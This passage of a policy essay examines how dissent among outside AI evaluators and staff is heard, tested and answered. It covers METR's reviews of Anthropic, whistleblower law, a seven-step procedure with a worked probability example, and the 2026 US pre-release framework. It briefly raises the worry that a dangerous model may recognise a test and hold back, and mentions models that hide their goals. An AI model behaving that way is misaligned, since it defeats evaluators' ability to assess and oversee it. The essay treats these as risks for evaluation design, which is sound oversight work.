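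The company's model report to the EU's AI Office must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company must also tell the office whether input from outsiders informed its decision to go ahead. So a disagreement should normally reach the regulator, but the company does not have to publish it or reply to it. The public may get only a summary of the model report, with commercially sensitive details removed. Evaluators are supposed to keep control over publishing their findings, but the code does not cancel nondisclosure agreements they have already signed.

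### Channels for staff

Employees can object much earlier than outside reviewers, but they risk their jobs. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not use contracts to stop criticism about risks, and would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would also support open criticism, and would not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

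The first request responded to OpenAI's practice of making departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter and later helped to write *AI 2027*, had refused to make the promise, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. That July, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities.

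California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these requests law. A frontier developer may not punish a protected employee who reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. These requirements come closer to a duty to reply than most arrangements for outside evaluators do.

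The act, however, protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Outside evaluators are not employees, so it does not protect them. It also does not protect someone who takes confidential information to a newspaper, although the letter's fourth request was for such protection.

The kind of disagreement METR had in 2025 would also be hard to raise this way, because someone who thinks the risk is low but the argument is overconfident isn't reporting a specific danger. They might still be able to report a breach, since the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

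No employee's use of the SB 53 provisions seems to have become public. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about the reports each year, which should at least show whether anyone is using the provisions. The closest thing to evidence from inside a company dates from 2025, when METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the pilot report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR had only the company's word for this, and the absence of reports could mean either that nobody was worried or that nobody dared to complain.

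### Which of the four questions secrecy leaves open

The first two questions have good answers in METR's case, since Anthropic heard METR's objections and anyone can read them with the reasons. But Anthropic chose the reviewers and the subject. Critics who think companies talk about catastrophe to distract from present harms had no part in the pilot, and would probably have wanted to review a different report.

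The third question has only a partial answer, since a company can revise one paragraph without explaining why it left another unchanged. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its leaders considered the reviews in any decision about a model, or whether anyone inside the company argued against a release. Anthropic has published reviews of its reasoning but apparently no minutes of its discussions about these decisions.

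On the fourth question, Anthropic and METR both expected that Opus 4 would not cause a catastrophe, and it has not. This is weak evidence about the disputed claims, because the model could have caused no harm even if METR's doubts were right. Even METR could not directly verify some of what it saw, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

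Secrecy also makes the reviewers' agreement harder to interpret. In its reviews of October 2025 and November 2026, METR accepted that the risk was low, and probably believed it. But Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, and the public might never have learned of a veto. Under the November terms, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so, which makes it much harder to block a review without the public knowing.

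## A procedure for frontier AI evaluation and policy foresight

METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic did not have to answer them one by one, and nobody had committed to checking later who was right. Several earlier cases each solved one part of this problem. The procedure below combines those parts in seven steps. Nobody has tried all seven together, so the only evidence for the procedure is the record of its parts.

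### Seven steps

1. Recruit reviewers for known differences in outlook, as INRA did for its working group on GM vines.
2. Collect each reviewer's judgement separately before any discussion, as Stirling and Mayer did in the British mapping study.
3. Write each dissent as a scenario with an observable sign. The scenario comes from the Dutch nanotechnology workshops, and the sign from the forecasters' cruxes.
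4. Add a test for that sign to the evaluation plan. The local committee in Alsace redesigned a field trial in this way after a winegrower asked about nematodes.
5. Publish a minority report, as the 2024 interim report on AI safety did with Ciarán Seoighe's notes.
6. Require a named decision-maker to reply in writing by a date. INRA's director general owed the working group such a reply, which took four months. An AI release won't wait that long, so the date matters.
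7. Score the dissent later and count the false alarms, as Hansen and Tickner did for regulation and the Forecasting Research Institute did for its tournament.

Experiments give the first two steps some support. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member held different information, and the best candidate stood out only if the group pooled it all. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed did so more often, even when none of them had favoured that candidate at first. Organisers therefore have a reason to recruit dissenters even if the dissenters are wrong.

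Recruiting at least two people with each outlook also helps. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer much less often when one other person disagreed with the group.

The third step is the most demanding for the dissenters, because an evaluator cannot test a claim as vague as "this model could be dangerous." A usable dissent describes who does what with the model, what goes wrong, what people could observe before that happens, and by what date they should expect to see it. Before anyone runs the test, the dissenters and the majority also write down how often they expect it to miss a real danger and how often they expect it to raise a false alarm.

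### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and twelve reviewers estimate the chance that it could break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Ten say 1% and two say 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.8%.

Neither the median nor the mean describes the panel well. The median would still be 1% if the two dissenters had said 99%, and nobody on the panel believes the mean of 5.8%. If the company's policy were to delay any model with a risk above 5%, it would release this one if it used the median and delay it if it used the mean, before anyone had tested anything.

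The dissenters propose a test in which the model spends two weeks attacking a replica of a grid's network. All twelve agree that the model would succeed 80% of the time if the danger is real, and 10% of the time if it is not, for instance because the replica happens to resemble a published exercise. After a positive result, each reviewer's new estimate is

new estimate = (old × 0.8) / (old × 0.8 + (1 − old) × 0.1)

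After a negative result, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and 0.9 replaces 0.1.

| | Ten reviewers | Two dissenters | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 30% | 5.8% |
| After a positive result | 7.5% | 77% | 19% |
| After a negative result | 0.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% |

The majority arrives at only 7.5%, even after such a worrying result, because it thinks just ten in every thousand models like this one are dangerous. If that is right, the test catches eight of those ten and also flags 99 of the 990 harmless models, so eight of the 107 positive results are real.

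Each test result multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the dissenters' odds stay about 42 times the majority's whatever the result. The test can still lead both groups to the same decision. After a positive result, both are above 5%, and even the majority would want to wait. After a negative result, the majority would release the model, but the dissenters, at 8.7%, would not. A second negative result from a different test with the same error rates would lower the dissenters' estimate to about 2%. Repeating the first test would not count, because it would probably produce the same errors.

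This assumes the reviewers agree about how good the test is. A dissenter could share METR's worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If the two dissenters think a dangerous model would hold back, so that the test catches it only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers their estimate that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 25%. The disagreement is then about the test, and the panel should spend its time on a better one.

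The dissenters put the probability of a positive result at 31% and the majority put it at 11%, so either result is weak evidence about which group judges better. A record of many dissents is more useful. If none of ten separate warnings at 30% comes true, the people who gave them have probably been overestimating, since this would happen only about 3% of the time if 30% were right. The scorer should look at the signs as well as the harm, because a company that heeds a warning and repairs its model may prevent the harm the dissenters predicted.

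### The American framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to agree on a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", including critical infrastructure operators. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public release may come later.

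The agencies also had to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be covered. This system would suit a reviewer worried about cyberattacks on the power grid, but it might include no tests for biological weapons or for models that hide their goals. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that models anyone can download would fall outside the review. The review would therefore leave out the concern that these models are more dangerous because their developers can't recall them.

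The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that one now exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the government cleared a broad launch. Conner admits that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and two episodes are weak evidence of a system, but companies that saw them are unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

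This makes it harder to say who should reply to a minority report. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported in August that the White House had put no single department or official in charge. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together. The sixth step could follow the powers that each person has in practice:

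- The NSA director replies to a dissent about whether a model counts as covered.
- An executive whom the developer names in advance replies to a dissent about releasing it.
- An official who asks the developer to hold a model back signs the request and replies to anyone on the panel who thought it unnecessary.

The last of these matters because a dissenting reviewer who thinks a model is safe enough to release deserves an answer as much as one who thinks it is dangerous.

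The table fits the seven steps into the 30 days and sets a slower version beside them.

| Step | Release decision | Policy foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | A standing panel, in place before any model arrives | About 30 people, with a third replaced each year |
| Judge separately | Days 1 to 3 | Months 1 and 2, by interview |
| Write scenarios and signs | Days 4 to 6 | Months 3 and 4 |
| Test | Days 7 to 20 | Months 5 to 8, by choosing statistics to follow |
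| Minority report | Day 23 | Month 9 |
| Written reply | Day 28 | Month 12 |
| Score | Six months after release, then yearly | Every year |

METR had two weeks to test Claude Mythos 5.1. That is enough time to run an existing test but rarely enough to invent one, so the panel should keep its old scenarios and tests and reuse them. The panel can also watch for signs during partners' early access, while few people have the model. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access to Mythos warned the government about the danger to critical infrastructure.

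### A slower version and the search for early warning signs

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future AI risks to be harder to handle case by case. A government that wants to prepare for them needs warning signs that appear years before a particular model does. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to look for such signs.

Researchers start with an important event, such as AI being used to manipulate elections. They interview people from several fields about what current methods can't yet do, and treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people what they know from their daily work. For example, a machine learning researcher can describe the limits of today's methods better than the path to human-level AI.

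The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes the second easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to something important, becomes a canary. Governments and researchers can track it, and citizens who would be affected can discuss it while there is still time to act.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that does economically relevant work about as well as an average adult. They used interviews with 25 experts to identify three candidate canaries, including flexible memory. But they drew the map themselves, so no group of experts has yet debated the links it shows.

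The method can lose minority views. If the group can't agree on the map, Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a vote, for example by majority. A majority vote would remove an arrow that only two of twelve experts believe in, along with the sign they would have watched for. The group could easily keep disputed arrows by drawing them in another colour, labelled with the names or number of their supporters, and watch for the resulting signs too.

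That will produce more false alarms, which Cremer and Whittlestone accept because they would rather watch some canaries that turn out not to matter than miss one that does. This seems right for monitoring, which takes few resources, but it would be a poor rule for delaying releases. They also warn that a good map of what AI still lacks could help developers progress faster.

Their other example, election manipulation, shows how quickly a canary can go out of date. They supposed that manipulation campaigns were held back because social media bots could not keep up a conversation. Within about two years, chatbots could talk fluently to anyone, yet the UN panel's report shows that experts still dispute whether AI has swung elections. A foresight panel therefore needs separate signs for when AI gains an ability and when it does harm.

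Suppose that three of a health ministry's 30 advisers expect AI to become very capable but to change hospitals little, the combination missing from the British government's scenarios. They could propose that fewer than one in four hospitals using AI to sort emergency patients by the end of 2028 would be a sign that they are right. The ministry could check this dissenting future by adding a question to an existing survey of hospitals, without anyone having to build or attack anything. The minister would reply to the advisers before the next spending plan, and might say that the plan works whether or not they are right.

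### When the evidence is secret

The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know what a reviewer could disclose under it. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and that every page was exempt from disclosure. The list that came with the reply includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). By mid-October it was unclear even which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

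Some secrecy is justified. An attacker could use a detailed scenario for attacking a power grid as instructions, and a published test may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise the test. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. So a minority report about a release will often need a full version for the decision-maker and a shorter one for the public.

The government's own list could be a model for the shorter one. The law required officials to describe each record they withheld, giving its title, date, length and the legal ground for withholding it. A panel could publish a similar index of dissents, giving the general subject, the number of reviewers on each side, their estimates before and after the test, the date of the reply and the name of the person who wrote it. It could also publish a hash of the full report, a short code computed from the text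 that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. When the secrecy ends, readers could use the hash to check that nobody has changed the dissent or the reply.

One legal ground the government cited for withholding the framework protects officials' internal deliberations, on the theory that people give franker advice in private. That is a fair point about officials, and the procedure keeps their discussions private. Reviewers, however, would know from the start that an index will appear. Some might still tone down their views, but the public can't judge a panel's agreement if it can't find out whether anyone disagreed.

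### When there is not enough time

In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the review might be too short to identify the risks. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The schedule in the table would have room for a test of only two or three days if the review lasted 14 days, while 90 days would let the panel design a new test and run a second one.

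Tests can also produce false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of failing each test, and a panel runs five independent tests on it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. A developer that had to cancel a launch after every false alarm would soon stop cooperating with a voluntary scheme. The panel should therefore choose the one or two tests whose results could change the decision, much as the forecasters ranked their cruxes. It should follow a positive result with a different test before taking further action. In the worked example, two positive results would raise the majority's estimate from 1% to 39%, and few of the ten would then consider the results a false alarm.

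If the test is still running on day 28, the decision-maker should record that the decision came before the result and explain why it could not wait. The panel then publishes the result when it arrives. This is a weaker safeguard than delaying the decision, but it prevents later accounts from treating an unfinished test as one that found no problem.

Time pressure is a good reason to record dissent in a simple form, but not to skip the separate judgements at the start, which take a few hours and can't be reconstructed afterwards.

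### Dissent from interested parties

The tobacco industry's campaign is the best-known precedent for false dissent. In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to pay for research. They then funded scientists and publicity for decades to keep the question looking unsettled. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public.

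A procedure that guarantees that dissenters' claims will be heard, tested and answered could help such a campaign. Banning everyone with a conflict of interest would not work, though, because most of the people who know AI models best work for the developers, used to, or hope to. A ban would also have excluded people with real arguments, such as R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. He was a paid consultant to British tobacco companies in the 1950s, and he suggested that some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

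Fisher's idea could be tested, because if genes were the whole explanation, giving up smoking should not reduce the risk. Richard Doll, who had counted the lung cancers among asbestos workers, was already following some 40,000 British doctors with Austin Bradford Hill, and they found that the risk fell among those who gave up. A defender of Fisher could reply that people who manage to stop may have different genes from those who don't, but each such reply makes the idea less plausible.

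The tobacco industry, by contrast, asked for more research without saying what result would satisfy it. The third step requires that statement, and the seventh penalizes repeated errors. Three more rules would help: reviewers should declare who pays them, a dissenter whose sign fails to appear by its date should have to offer a new one before claiming another test, and the decision-maker should not have to wait until the dissenters are satisfied, which is what the tobacco companies most wanted governments to do.

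These rules offer less protection against a party that controls the panel. If the developer picked all twelve reviewers, the ten at 1% might be the ones with an interest, and the median would then be the manufactured opinion. Rivals and campaigners can also gain from exaggerating a danger. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the panel, and the scoring should penalize false reassurances as strictly as false alarms.

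### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

An organiser who can't find a dissenter may consider appointing one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested appointed dissenters in two experiments, and describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay the victim of an accident. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant read arguments that supposedly came from the other three but had been written in advance by the researchers. In some groups, all the others agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for a high sum, either out of real conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

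Participants who faced a real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed, so an exercise meant to raise doubts seems to have reassured them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the position she argued, one they knew disagreed with it, and one whose view they did not know. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. The devil's advocate known to believe her own arguments did no better than the other two, although she held the same view as the real dissenter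 and typed the same words.

The experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone reached the right decision. Roberto (2012), a management researcher, reports on an experiment in which groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better at solving a mystery than groups without one. This is compatible with Nemeth's main finding that a real dissenter is better than a devil's advocate, because the experiment compared a devil's advocate with no challenge at all. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both kinds of dissent on 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

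For a panel on AI, this makes it worth considerable effort to find someone who holds the minority view, with an appointed critic as the second choice. The first step also carries a risk, because if the organiser introduces a reviewer as "our sceptic", the others may take the reviewer's arguments as a performance, as they did with the devil's advocate who meant what she said. The organiser can publish how it selected the panel without saying who was chosen for which outlook. If nobody suitable will join, it can still interview a critic outside the panel.

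From 1587 until it abolished the traditional post in 1983, the Catholic Church used a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic who had called her a fraud. According to Nemeth, the Church listened to his case and decided it was irrelevant.
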